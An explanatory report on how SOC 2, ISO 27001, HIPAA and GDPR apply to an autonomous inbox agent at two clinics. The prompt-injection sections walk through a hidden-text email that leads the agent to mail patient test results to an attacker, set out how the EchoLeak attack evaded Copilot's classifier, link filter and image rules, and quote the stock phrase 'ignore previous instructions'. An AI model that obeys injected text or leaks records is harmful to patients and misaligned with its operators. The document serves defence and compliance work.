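# Applying SOC 2, ISO 27001, HIPAA and GDPR to autonomous AI agents

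## What the four regimes require and what an AI agent does

SOC 2, ISO 27001, HIPAA and GDPR are four regimes for protecting information. SOC 2 is a type of audit report that the American accounting profession developed for companies that provide services to other companies. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, is the US law behind the main federal rules on health information. GDPR, the General Data Protection Regulation, is the European Union's law on personal data. A company that sells software to clinics in both the US and the EU will usually have to deal with all four.

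The four regimes were written with two things in mind: people, and software that does what its code specifies. An AI agent fits neither description well. It is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by reading information and calling tools, which are outside functions such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, and its next action depends on what it has read. A control (a technical or organisational measure meant to reduce a stated risk) can therefore work as designed while patient data still reach the wrong person.

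Suppose a software vendor sells an inbox agent to a US clinic subject to HIPAA and a Spanish clinic subject to GDPR. At each clinic, the agent handles 400 patient messages a day. It looks up records, books appointments and sends documents such as referral letters and test results. The vendor's sales staff show both clinics its SOC 2 Type II report and ISO 27001 certificate. How far the clinics can rely on these documents depends on what the agent does and what each regime covers.

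### The working cycle of an agent

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) list five properties that distinguish agents from other AI systems. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things in the outside world, and adjusts its plan to the results. They regard tool calling as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. In practice, an agent works through these steps in a loop. For example, a patient might write to move Thursday's appointment and ask the clinic to send the latest blood results to a specialist.

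1. *Instructions.* The vendor or the clinic has written a standing text that describes the job: answer administrative requests, pass medical questions to a nurse, and so on. A list of tools accompanies it, with the name of each tool, its purpose and the values it needs, such as a patient number and a date.
2. *Reading.* An ordinary program that surrounds the model adds the patient's message to this text.
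3. *Choice of action.* The model processes the whole text and generates more text. The new text can be a plain reply, or it can be a structured request to use a tool, for instance a search for the patient by name and date of birth.
4. *Tool call.* The model has no connection of its own to the records system. The surrounding program picks up the request and runs it, using an account that the clinic has set up.
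5. *Result.* The records system returns the patient's file, and the program adds the file to the text.
6. *Next step.* The model runs again on the longer text. It may now request the calendar, then the document store, then the mail server. The cycle stops when the model generates a final reply, when the program reaches a limit on the number of steps, or when the case goes to a member of staff.

The model generates the order of these steps for each message, so two patients who want the same thing but word it differently may set off different sequences. A conventional booking system follows a sequence that developers wrote in code, which a tester can go through branch by branch. The clinic's instructions and the patient's message also both reach the model as text, which makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow someone other than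 its operator or user.

An agent's actions also change the data it reads later. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) describe a loop from data to model to agent to action and back to new data. If the agent books the wrong slot on Monday, that error is in the calendar it consults on Tuesday. They also separate access control, which governs the data an agent can reach, from action control, which governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them. These terms are their own rather than established ones, but the distinction matters for the clinics. Permission to read a blood result does not include permission to mail it to an address that arrived in a message an hour ago. A conventional list of access rights deals mostly with reading and writing.

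Nannini and colleagues describe a range of autonomy, from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that complete many steps alone. If a typical message takes four tool calls, which is a modest assumption, the agent makes 1,600 calls a day in each clinic. A receptionist who had to confirm every call would have little time for anything else, which gives a clinic a reason to allow the agent more autonomy.

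Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the kind of external actions it performs and the people whose rights those actions affect, and hardly at all on its internal design. The provider's first task is therefore to list the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The list for the inbox agent is short, since it only reads messages and records, writes to the calendar and sends documents to outside recipients. Sending documents deserves the most attention, because staff can correct a calendar entry but cannot recall a test result sent to the wrong person.

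### SOC 2

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) is a form of attestation in which an independent accountant examines an organisation's controls and reports an opinion on them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026), a guide by a practising auditor, calls "SOC 2 certified" the most common misunderstanding in the field, since no governing body grants a certificate. Pierce recalls a client whose supplier had put together its own "SOC 2", with a system description and a list of controls but no auditor's opinion.

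The auditor judges the controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which cover five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. The criteria are general, and the company's management designs its own controls to meet them. Criterion CC6.2, for example, requires that an organisation "registers and authorizes new internal and external users" before it gives them access, and that it removes access when the authorisation ends. A company can satisfy the auditor with request tickets that a manager approves, or with an automatic link to its personnel system. Each criterion has points of focus, which help explain it but are not requirements. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) allows management to adapt them or consider other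 characteristics.

A Type I report gives an opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed as of a single date. A Type II report adds an opinion on operating effectiveness, meaning whether the controls worked as designed throughout a period, and describes each test and its result. The period usually lasts three to twelve months, and Pierce's firm recommends at least six. In a made-up example from Pierce's guide, the control is that departing employees lose access to production systems within one business day. The auditor samples 25 departures and finds two people who kept their access for 9 and 16 days. The report lists this as an exception, but an exception does not by itself lead to a negative opinion. Most reports give a clean opinion, and many of those contain a few exceptions, so a careful customer reads the test results too.

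Type II is therefore the stronger evidence, and the vendor in the example has it. The two clinics would still have to check three things. The first is whether the auditor examined the agent as part of the system. If the vendor launched it after the period ended, or left it out of the system description, the report contains no evidence about it. The second is which categories the report covers. Many of Pierce's clients begin with security alone, which Pierce considers perfectly legitimate. But the processing integrity category covers whether processing is "complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized", which is close to the main question for an agent that books appointments and mails documents. The third is the section on the controls that customers must operate themselves, since the auditor's conclusions may depend on the clinic operating them.

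Another limit of SOC 2 is that many of its criteria depend on the company's own objectives. These criteria contain the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives", and the AICPA explains that in a SOC 2 examination those objectives relate to the company's commitments to its customers and the requirements it has set for its system. If the vendor has promised encryption and good uptime but nothing about whom the agent may send documents to, a competent auditor could complete the examination without testing whether those recipients are restricted.

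No law requires a SOC 2 report, but customers can require one by contract, and banks, hospitals and large companies often refuse to share data with a supplier that has none. A SOC 2 report also does not establish that a company complies with the law. The AICPA says accountants generally do not use the Trust Services Criteria to assess legal compliance, and Pierce notes that a SOC 2 examination does not evaluate HIPAA requirements unless the company pays for an expanded version that maps its controls to them.

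The edition in force is the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus)* (2023), whose points of focus date from 2022. That revision left the criteria themselves unchanged, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022). An auditor who examines the inbox agent in December 2026 therefore uses criteria from 2017. The AICPA has proposed new criteria that would apply from 31 December 2027, according to Umesh's *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (2026).

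### ISO 27001

The current, third edition of ISO 27001 (ISO, 2022) sets requirements for an information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to find and deal with its security risks. A certification body, rather than ISO itself, certifies that an organisation meets the standard.

The core of ISO 27001 is a procedure. The organisation first decides which of its activities the system covers, and top management assigns responsibilities. The organisation then sets criteria for the risks it is willing to accept, identifies risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its information, and names an owner for each risk. It estimates how bad and how likely each risk is, and ranks them. It then chooses how to treat the risks, determines the controls it needs, and compares these with the reference list in Annex A to make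 sure it has not overlooked any necessary controls. Finally, it writes a Statement of Applicability, which records the necessary controls, why they are included, whether they are in place, and why any Annex A controls were left out.

Annex A has 93 controls in four themes, down from 114 controls in the previous edition, according to *ISO 27001*, a guide by the security firm Bright Defense. An organisation can exclude a control if it can justify doing so, and it can add controls of its own design or from any other source. It cannot exclude the requirements in clauses 4 to 10, which contain the procedure. The vendor could therefore add a control made for agents, such as a filter outside the model that blocks any document addressed to a recipient who is not in the patient's file. Annex A has no entry that would force the vendor to consider this filter, so whether it exists depends on whether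 somebody identified the risk.

Assessing risk is harder for an agent than for most systems. ISO 27001 requires repeated risk assessments to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", and it requires the organisation to estimate the realistic likelihood of each risk. A security manager can estimate how likely laptops are to be lost from years of past losses. To estimate how likely the agent is to mail a blood result to the wrong specialist, the vendor may have a few months of data, and the likelihood could change when the vendor adopts a new model or rewrites a paragraph of the agent's instructions.

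An ISO 27001 certificate gives a customer less evidence than a SOC 2 Type II report. It confirms that the management system meets the standard, but it does not include the auditor's tests and results. The clinics should ask for the certificate's scope and the Statement of Applicability. A vendor could hold a valid certificate that covers its offices and hosting operation but not the team that builds the agent.

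Like SOC 2, ISO 27001 is voluntary and becomes binding through contracts. The 2022 edition is current, and ISO (2024) published an amendment to it on climate action. The transition period for the 2013 edition ended on 31 October 2025, as Bright Defense notes, so a certificate that refers to that edition is out of date.

### HIPAA

Unlike SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which are voluntary, HIPAA is law. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has issued several sets of rules under it. The Privacy Rule limits how organisations may use and disclose protected health information (PHI), which is identifiable health information that HIPAA covers. The Security Rule requires safeguards for electronic PHI, and a separate rule covers breach notification. The rules apply to covered entities (health plans, clearinghouses and most healthcare providers) and to their business associates, the firms that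 handle PHI for them. The US clinic is a covered entity and the agent's vendor is its business associate.

The Security Rule requires an organisation to analyse the risks to its electronic PHI, name an official responsible for security, manage its workforce's access and keep written policies. The organisation has considerable freedom to choose its measures, provided they are reasonable and appropriate for its size, technology and risks. In January 2025 HHS proposed to limit that freedom with more specific requirements, including encryption and multi-factor authentication.

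No official certificate of HIPAA compliance exists. HHS, in *Are we required to certify our organization's compliance with the standards?*, explains that the Security Rule requires a periodic technical and non-technical evaluation of an organisation's security policies and procedures, which the organisation can do itself or hire an outside firm to do. Some firms call their product a certification, but HHS does not recognise these certifications. An organisation that holds one still has the same legal obligations, and HHS can still find it in violation.

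In a separate answer, HHS states that certification, whether by the business associate itself or by a third party, cannot replace the written agreement that the Privacy Rule requires. The US clinic therefore needs a business associate agreement with the vendor before the inbox agent reads any messages, however good the vendor's SOC 2 report is. The clinic may use the report as evidence in its own risk analysis, but the clinic remains responsible for the conclusion.

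### GDPR

GDPR has applied directly in every EU member state since May 2018, and it covers personal data of all kinds. Nannini and colleagues list it as applicable even to ordinary customer-service agents, because queries and order histories contain personal data. The inbox agent handles health data, for which Article 9 sets stricter conditions. Under GDPR, the controller decides why and how personal data are used, and the processor handles them on the controller's behalf. The Spanish clinic is the controller and the vendor is its processor, at least as long as the vendor uses the data only as the clinic instructs. Article 28 requires a contract between them.

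Article 5 of the GDPR sets out principles such as using data only for stated purposes and keeping no more than those purposes need. It also makes the controller responsible for showing that it complies. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost, and the nature and purposes of the processing. It lists some measures, such as encryption and regular testing, and leaves organisations to choose the rest. National authorities enforce the regulation, in Spain chiefly the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos. Fines for breaching the basic principles can reach 20 million euros or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits for breaching the security duties are half those figures.

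Unlike HIPAA, GDPR provides for certification. Under Article 42, an approved body can certify that particular processing operations comply. Certification is voluntary, lasts at most three years, and does not reduce the responsibility of the controller or the processor. A company can use a certificate as one element in demonstrating compliance, and an authority takes it into account when deciding on a fine. Article 42 certification assesses the processing of personal data against criteria approved by a data protection authority or the European Data Protection Board. The vendor's ISO 27001 certificate does not qualify because it covers a security management system, which can be well run even if the clinic had no lawful reason to collect the data being processed.

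### What the four have in common

The four regimes differ in legal force, but all of them start from risk. ISO 27001 sets out the risk assessment step by step, SOC 2 has a group of criteria for it, HIPAA requires a risk analysis, and GDPR ties the level of security to the level of risk. None of them specifies in advance every measure a given system needs.

They are also largely technology-neutral. ISO describes its requirements as generic and applicable to organisations of any type, size or nature, and GDPR's preamble states that the protection of individuals should not depend on the techniques used. An AI agent can therefore be covered without being specifically mentioned, which vendors sometimes miss. If the inbox agent touches PHI, the Security Rule applies to it just as it does to a filing database. The drawback of this neutrality is that a clinic can read all four texts in full without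 learning what an adequate control on an agent would be.

Where the texts are concrete, they rely on named people, known systems and documented procedures. The people are ISO's risk owners, HIPAA's security official, and the employees whose background checks and leaving dates a SOC 2 auditor samples. Companies describe their systems in scope statements and GDPR's records of processing, and since 2022 the SOC 2 points of focus have also covered data flows and the inventory of assets. EY notes that the 2022 revision of the points of focus also encourages companies to consider accounts that belong to no person, such as system and service accounts, when they assess access. But a service account traditionally belongs to a program with a fixed job, such as a nightly backup, so an administrator can predict what the program will do with its access rights.

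Procedures raise the greatest difficulty. One of Pierce's tests of a policy is whether it matches what people do day to day. A clinic's procedure for releasing records might require staff to confirm the patient's identity, check that the recipient is treating the patient, and log the release. A receptionist can learn this procedure and be held accountable for not following it, and a programmer can build it into a form that will not submit until every box is ticked. An AI agent receives the procedure as a paragraph in its instructions. It will usually follow that paragraph, but the model generates its next step from all the text it is given, including the patient's message.

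## When text an agent reads changes what it does

The clinic's instructions and the patient's message reach the model as a single text, and no mechanism inside the model keeps the two apart. A language model uses all the text so far to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), adds that token to the text, and repeats the process. The clinic's rule about releasing records, the patient's date of birth and a sentence that a stranger has hidden in an attachment all feed into that prediction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025, that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data.

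Programs usually put special markers around the operator's instructions, and model developers train their models to give those instructions priority over anything in a retrieved document. This makes a model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions, but giving priority to the operator is a learned tendency, and nobody can list its exceptions in advance.

### Why databases are easier to protect

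Security teams often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, which attackers have used for nearly 30 years against applications that use databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. Suppose a clinic's website lets visitors search by surname and builds each query by pasting whatever the visitor typed into a line of SQL. A visitor who types a surname followed by SQL commands can make the database run those commands, and may obtain the whole patient table.

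A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the database a query with an empty slot where the surname belongs. The database works out the query's structure first, so whatever the visitor typed can only fill the slot. A developer can confirm from the code that the slot exists, and the protection holds for every input.

A language model has no such slot, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. SQL injection peaked around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases but before most of them had protected themselves. David C warns of a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into their applications without planning for prompt injection.

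For the inbox agent, the boundary is hard even to define. One of David C's examples is a recruitment system that scores CVs. A CV shouldn't contain instructions, so any instruction in one is suspect. A patient's message, by contrast, is supposed to make the agent do something, such as move an appointment. An agent that ignored every request in a message would be useless to the clinic. The clinic needs to limit which requests each sender can make, and the model has to infer that limit partly from text the sender wrote.

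### A hostile email at the clinic

Suppose a stranger emails the clinic's ordinary address. The visible text is a question about opening hours. Below it, in white text on a white background, is a passage meant for the agent that presents a transfer of documents as routine clinic business. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), calls this a "zero-click" attack because nobody at the clinic has to open the message or follow a link.

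The mail server accepts the email, which comes from a genuine domain. The malware scanner finds no executable code in it. The surrounding program adds the text, including the white letters, to the model's input, and the model generates a request to look up a patient named in the passage. The program runs this request through the clinic's account, which has a valid login and permission to read patient records. The model then generates a request to send the patient's latest test results to an outside address. The account also has permission to send documents, so the mail server sends the results over an encrypted connection. The two new log entries look much like hundreds of others from the same day.

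The login was genuine, the account used only permissions it had, and encryption protected the results on their way to the attacker. An auditor who tested the login, permission and encryption controls for a SOC 2 report could find no exception, because they all concern the account rather than where the request came from.

Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988 after an incident with a compiler, a program that turns source code into software. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

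Engineers can fix the ordinary form of the problem by, for example, making the system check the user's own permission for the file as well as the compiler's. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so there is no equivalent fix. Designers should assume that an attacker can get the model to request any tool it has, and ask how much damage that would do.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail and files, had this weakness. Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim Security, found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. It became public in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711.

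The attack began with an ordinary-looking email to an employee, who did not need to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot's search retrieved the email as background, along with internal documents. The email's text led the model to write internal information into the web address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent out the address, including the internal information. The AEPD guidance lists this technique among the threats to agents.

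Microsoft had defences at several points along this path. A classifier looked for injected instructions but missed the email, which was written as if to its human reader and never mentioned AI. A filter removed external links but missed those written in one of the less common formats. A browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses, but these included a Microsoft service that would fetch content from elsewhere. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and reported that it had affected no customers.

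The link filter and the browser rule were fixed rules, not models, but both still failed because whoever wrote them had overlooked a case. The attack also did not need a tool for sending mail, so a clinic that takes such a tool away from its agent would still have to check what the agent's replies can cause a browser to load.

### How often attacks succeed

Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the documents about testing that accompany a new model. The rates vary widely with the agent's task and the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards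 reduced that last figure to 57.1 per cent.

Later models do better. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) uses a test that the security firm Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several model developers. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that worked against several models from the winning entries in its public competitions, in which people attack agents. The attacks cover 37 scenarios in which an agent could leak private data, destroy files or send money. Fable 5.1 failed in 1.0 per cent of cases when the attacker had 15 attempts, mostly in scenarios where the model controlled a screen. In the tool-use scenarios, which are closest to the inbox agent, the rate was 0.0 per cent.

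In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. It failed on 3.77 per cent of indirect attacks, in which the hostile text arrives through an email, a web page or a file. For web browsing, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives a failure rate of 3.7 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on its own and zero with two layers of protective software.

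| Model and setting | Extent of test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control | 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control | 200 attempts | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen control with safeguards | 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 129 scenarios | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, browser with two safeguard layers | 129 scenarios | 0% |
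| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks | Average over OpenAI's tests | 3.77% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan test | 1 attempt | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan test | 15 attempts | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gray Swan test | 15 attempts | 9.2% |

These numbers are less reliable than they look. Gray Swan's attackers developed their entries against other models, and nobody adapted them to Fable 5.1. Anthropic notes that models which took part in the competitions usually score worse because people tailored attacks to them, so it leaves them out of its comparison. A determined attacker would also tailor attacks to the target model. The score also depends on the edition of the test. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0 per cent at 15 attempts for Opus 5 in July. The rate was 4.8 per cent in September, after the test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Nothing in Anthropic's card suggests that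 Opus 5 itself had become weaker.

Despite these doubts, the differences between suppliers are large enough to matter. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result outside Anthropic, and most of the other models had rates between 24 and 53 per cent at 15 attempts. The ranking is approximate because some models may have run with extra safeguards and others without. Still, a clinic should ask its vendor which model the agent uses.

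The clinic cannot learn the probability of losing a record from any system card. OpenAI's percentages, as TechRepublic points out, measure how often attempts succeed in a test environment. The clinic would also need to know how many hostile messages it will receive, and an attacker who wants one particular patient's file can send 200 emails as easily as one.

### Filters, training and limits outside the model

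A filter examines text before the model acts on it. The crudest kind blocks known phrases, and David C advises against relying on it because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Better filters are trained models, and Anthropic runs one on tool results in many of its products. These filters offer no guarantee, and the EchoLeak attack got past one. Filters also block legitimate messages. A patient's email saying "please ignore my previous email, Thursday is fine after all" could be blocked because its wording is close to the best-known injection, "ignore previous instructions."

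Training changes the model so that it follows instructions in documents less often. It has probably contributed a good deal to the recent results, since Gray Swan tested the Claude models without any software made specifically to stop injection. Training interferes little with the user's day-to-day work, but it does not guarantee that the model will ignore such instructions. More training does not always help either, because a large collection of attacks may consist of one attack repeated many times. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

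The remaining approach is to restrict the agent's actions in ordinary code, so that the limits hold whatever text the model generates. David C recommends that designers concentrate on this. OpenAI advises companies that authorisation controls must still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. Nannini and colleagues list placing privilege limits outside the model as one of the distinctive compliance problems of agents.

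The inbox agent's filter, which blocks documents to any recipient who is not in the patient's file, would be a limit of this sort, provided it also checks that the document belongs to the same patient. The agent can read records but cannot change them, so a hostile email cannot make it add an address to the file. If the filter's code is correct, no injected text can make the agent send a document to anyone who is not in the patient's file.

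The guarantee is also limited to documents the agent sends. A blood result pasted into a reply would never pass through the document filter. David C quotes a principle from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. At the clinic, the surrounding program would identify the sender before the model runs and make only that patient's record available. If a stranger asked about opening hours, the agent could not open any record. Someone who had taken over a patient's mail account could still obtain that one patient's data.

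Such limits reduce what the agent can do. The patient in the earlier example wanted blood results sent to a specialist. If the specialist is not yet in the file, the filter stops the document, and a staff member has to handle the request. How often that happens depends on the clinic, and the vendor should be able to measure it in a trial.

A 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich describes a system called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program of steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and returns values such as a date or a name. An interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks it against security policies before running a tool. Hostile text can therefore corrupt a value but cannot add a step. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of a standard set of agent tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected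 agent. The clinic would have to adapt the design, because CaMeL relies on a trusted user to make the request and the clinic's requests come from outside. The vendor could instead write the few permitted sequences of steps itself.

Most products combine several of these measures. In the browser tests, a filter on incoming text and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions together reduced successful attacks on Opus 5 to zero. An attacker has to defeat both. The classifier resembles a limit outside the model, but it can misclassify an action, whereas comparing two email addresses gives the same result every time.

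### The rule of two

The AEPD guidance contains a short rule for deciding which agents need limits of this kind, and the rule comes from web browser development. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a documentation page from the open-source project behind Google Chrome, tells developers to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In an unsafe language such as C++, a programming mistake can let an attacker tamper with the computer's memory. Code that decodes images from the internet has to accept untrustworthy files, so developers must write it in a safer language or run it in a process with low privilege. Chrome's security team generally refuses new code that combines all three.

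The AEPD dates the browser rule to 2021. Willison, in *Chromium Docs*, puts it in 2019, and the Chromium page cites bug counts from March 2019, which fits the earlier date better. Willison had separately described a "lethal trifecta" for agents, which consists of private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) acknowledges both as models. It proposes that an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

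- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes something or communicates with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. Meta would require human approval or another reliable means of validation.

A browser developer can remove a whole class of bugs by replacing the unsafe programming language, but an agent developer cannot replace the language model. The weak component is always there, so the rule can only limit which powers the agent combines with it. Meta presents the rule as provisional until research makes it possible to detect and refuse injections reliably.

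The AEPD illustrates its version with an agent that answers email automatically. The agent accepts messages without any assurance that they are harmless, has unrestricted access to sensitive information, and acts without supervision. The AEPD says nobody should allow this configuration. Apart from the calendar, this agent is more or less the same as the inbox agent.

Meta suggests three ways to restrict an email agent. It can read messages only from trusted senders, which wouldn't work for a clinic that has to hear from new patients. It can work without private data, but then it could answer little beyond questions about opening hours. Or it can send messages only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. The third option suits the clinics, and the recipient filter is one way to build it.

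However, the Spanish clinic has less freedom than Meta's version suggests. If an agent reads uncontrolled input and can reach sensitive information, the AEPD wants the organisation to prevent it from taking any automatic action without human supervision, whether the effect is inside or outside the organisation. On a strict reading, that covers a calendar entry as well as a posted document, and a list of trusted recipients would not be enough.

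The guidance is not law, but the AEPD enforces the GDPR in Spain, so a clinic that departs from the rule should expect to explain why. *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, advises companies across Europe to treat the guidance as the current benchmark, since no other European authority had published anything as detailed.

Meeting the rule does not make an agent safe. Meta warns that the rule does not cover an agent's own errors or excessive privileges, and that a person may approve a request without reading it. The AEPD calls the rule a minimum with a cybersecurity focus. An agent that meets it could still use outdated records, or more personal data than the task needs.

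### What the regimes require against a weakness with no complete fix

None of the four texts mentions prompt injection, so their duties apply to it through the risk assessment each requires. They differ in whose losses the assessment must consider and who may accept the remaining risk.

| Regime | Duty | Losses that count | Who accepts the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | Analyse risks to electronic PHI, protect against reasonably anticipated threats, and reduce risk to a reasonable and appropriate level | Confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic PHI | Clinic and vendor, each answerable to HHS |
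| GDPR, Articles 32 and 35 | Provide security appropriate to the risk, and carry out an impact assessment first if high risk is likely | Harm to the rights and freedoms of patients | Clinic, which must consult the authority if high risk remains |
| ISO 27001, risk treatment | Choose a treatment for each risk and compare the result with the organisation's own criteria | Confidentiality, integrity and availability of the organisation's information | The named risk owner |
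| SOC 2, criteria CC3.1 to CC3.4 | Set clear objectives, then identify and analyse risks to them, including fraud and significant changes | Failure to meet the company's objectives | Management |

**HIPAA.** The Security Rule requires protection against "any reasonably anticipated threats or hazards" to electronic PHI. By the end of 2026, an organisation could hardly claim not to have anticipated prompt injection. David C notes that OWASP, a software security foundation, ranks it first among attacks on applications built with language models. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for it. The clinic and the vendor must therefore each include it in their risk analysis and take measures to reduce the risk to a "reasonable and appropriate level". They may consider cost, among other factors, when choosing these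 measures.

The Office for Civil Rights (OCR) is the part of HHS that enforces HIPAA. Its director, Paula Stannard, told a conference in April 2026 that the Security Rule applies to AI in the same way as to any other technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026). The office already pursues organisations that have not done a thorough risk analysis, and it will now also pursue those without a detailed plan for managing the risks. A clinic that rated prompt injection as a high risk but had no plan for managing it would fall into the second group.

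The revision of the HIPAA Security Rule that HHS proposed in January 2025 is not yet final. HHS proposed it in response to a rise in large data breaches and received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. HHS had planned to issue the final version in May 2026, but the federal regulatory agenda now projects July 2027, according to Bourque (2026) in *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027*. The agenda also moved the proposal from the "final rule stage" to "long-term actions", as Paubox, a supplier of secure email, noted. Morgan Lewis reports that OCR is reviewing the text in light of a March 2026 presidential strategy that calls for "common sense regulation", so the content could change as well as the date.

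In the meantime, the existing rule remains fully enforceable, according to the law firm Clark Hill. Medcurity's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed to July 2027* adds that nothing has lapsed, because the amendments had never been in force. The revision would help the clinic in some respects. Clark Hill's summary of the proposal includes technology inventories, more prescriptive risk analyses, vulnerability testing and closer oversight of business associates. An inventory would at least require someone to record the agent. The proposal also includes multi-factor authentication and wider encryption, but these would not have stopped the hostile email.

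**GDPR.** Article 32(4) requires the clinic and the vendor to make sure that any natural person acting under their authority handles personal data only on the controller's instructions. This covers an employee who mails out a record because a stranger asked for it. An agent is not a natural person, so the article's general duty of security has to cover the same mistake by an agent.

Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. According to the AEPD, whether using an agent meets that test depends on the processing and the type of agent. An organisation that already has an assessment should review it when it introduces an agent. Article 35 lists large-scale processing of health data as a case that requires an assessment, so the Spanish clinic, with 400 messages a day, should probably assume it needs one.

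If the assessment shows a high risk that the clinic cannot sufficiently reduce, Article 36 requires the clinic to consult the AEPD before the processing starts. The AEPD's guidance describes almost the same agent as one that nobody should allow.

ISO 27001 is the most explicit about accepting risk. The risk owner approves the treatment plan and accepts the residual risk, and an auditor will want to see the record. The companion standard ISO 27005 lists the options as avoiding, modifying, sharing or retaining a risk. A vendor can therefore retain the risk of prompt injection and keep its certificate, provided the decision follows from its own criteria. Similarly, a point of focus under SOC 2's CC3.2 suggests that management consider whether to accept, avoid, reduce or share each risk. CC3.4 covers changes that could significantly affect the company's controls, and launching an agent is clearly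 such a change. If the vendor's risk register from the month of the launch has no entry for prompt injection, a good auditor should ask about it.

### Accepting the risk or refusing the design

A vendor can reasonably argue for accepting the risk. Receptionists send letters to the wrong address, and some give out information to callers who pretend to be relatives, but no regulator concludes that clinics should stop employing them. If hostile messages fail nearly every time in tests, the agent may well leak less than the staff do. The AEPD itself tells organisations to accept that failures can happen and to plan how to limit the damage.

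The comparison with staff is weak in one respect, because receptionists make separate mistakes while every customer of the vendor runs the same agent. Anthropic observes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. A vendor with 300 clinics could go two years without an incident and then have a hundred in one morning, so its risk owner could learn very little about the risk from those two years.

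Under ISO 27001, a manager at the vendor signs to accept the risk, but the patient whose test results reach a stranger bears it and has no say. The GDPR handles this better than the other regimes because it measures risk by the harm to the patient. Accepting the risk is also hard to defend when a cheap measure would have removed most of it. A recipient check probably takes a few days of programming, plus staff time for the documents it stops. HIPAA's standard of reasonable measures and the reference to cost in Article 32 of the GDPR would both count against a clinic that had gone without one.

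Refusing certain combinations outright also has problems. The properties in the rule of two are matters of degree. A discharge letter from the regional hospital seems trustworthy, but an attacker can take over the hospital's mail account. Most office agents worth paying for read messages, have access to sensitive data and take actions, and Meta concedes that some sought-after uses, such as background processes, fit the rule badly. Even Chromium contains older code that breaks the browser rule. The project repairs that code over time but focuses on preventing new violations.

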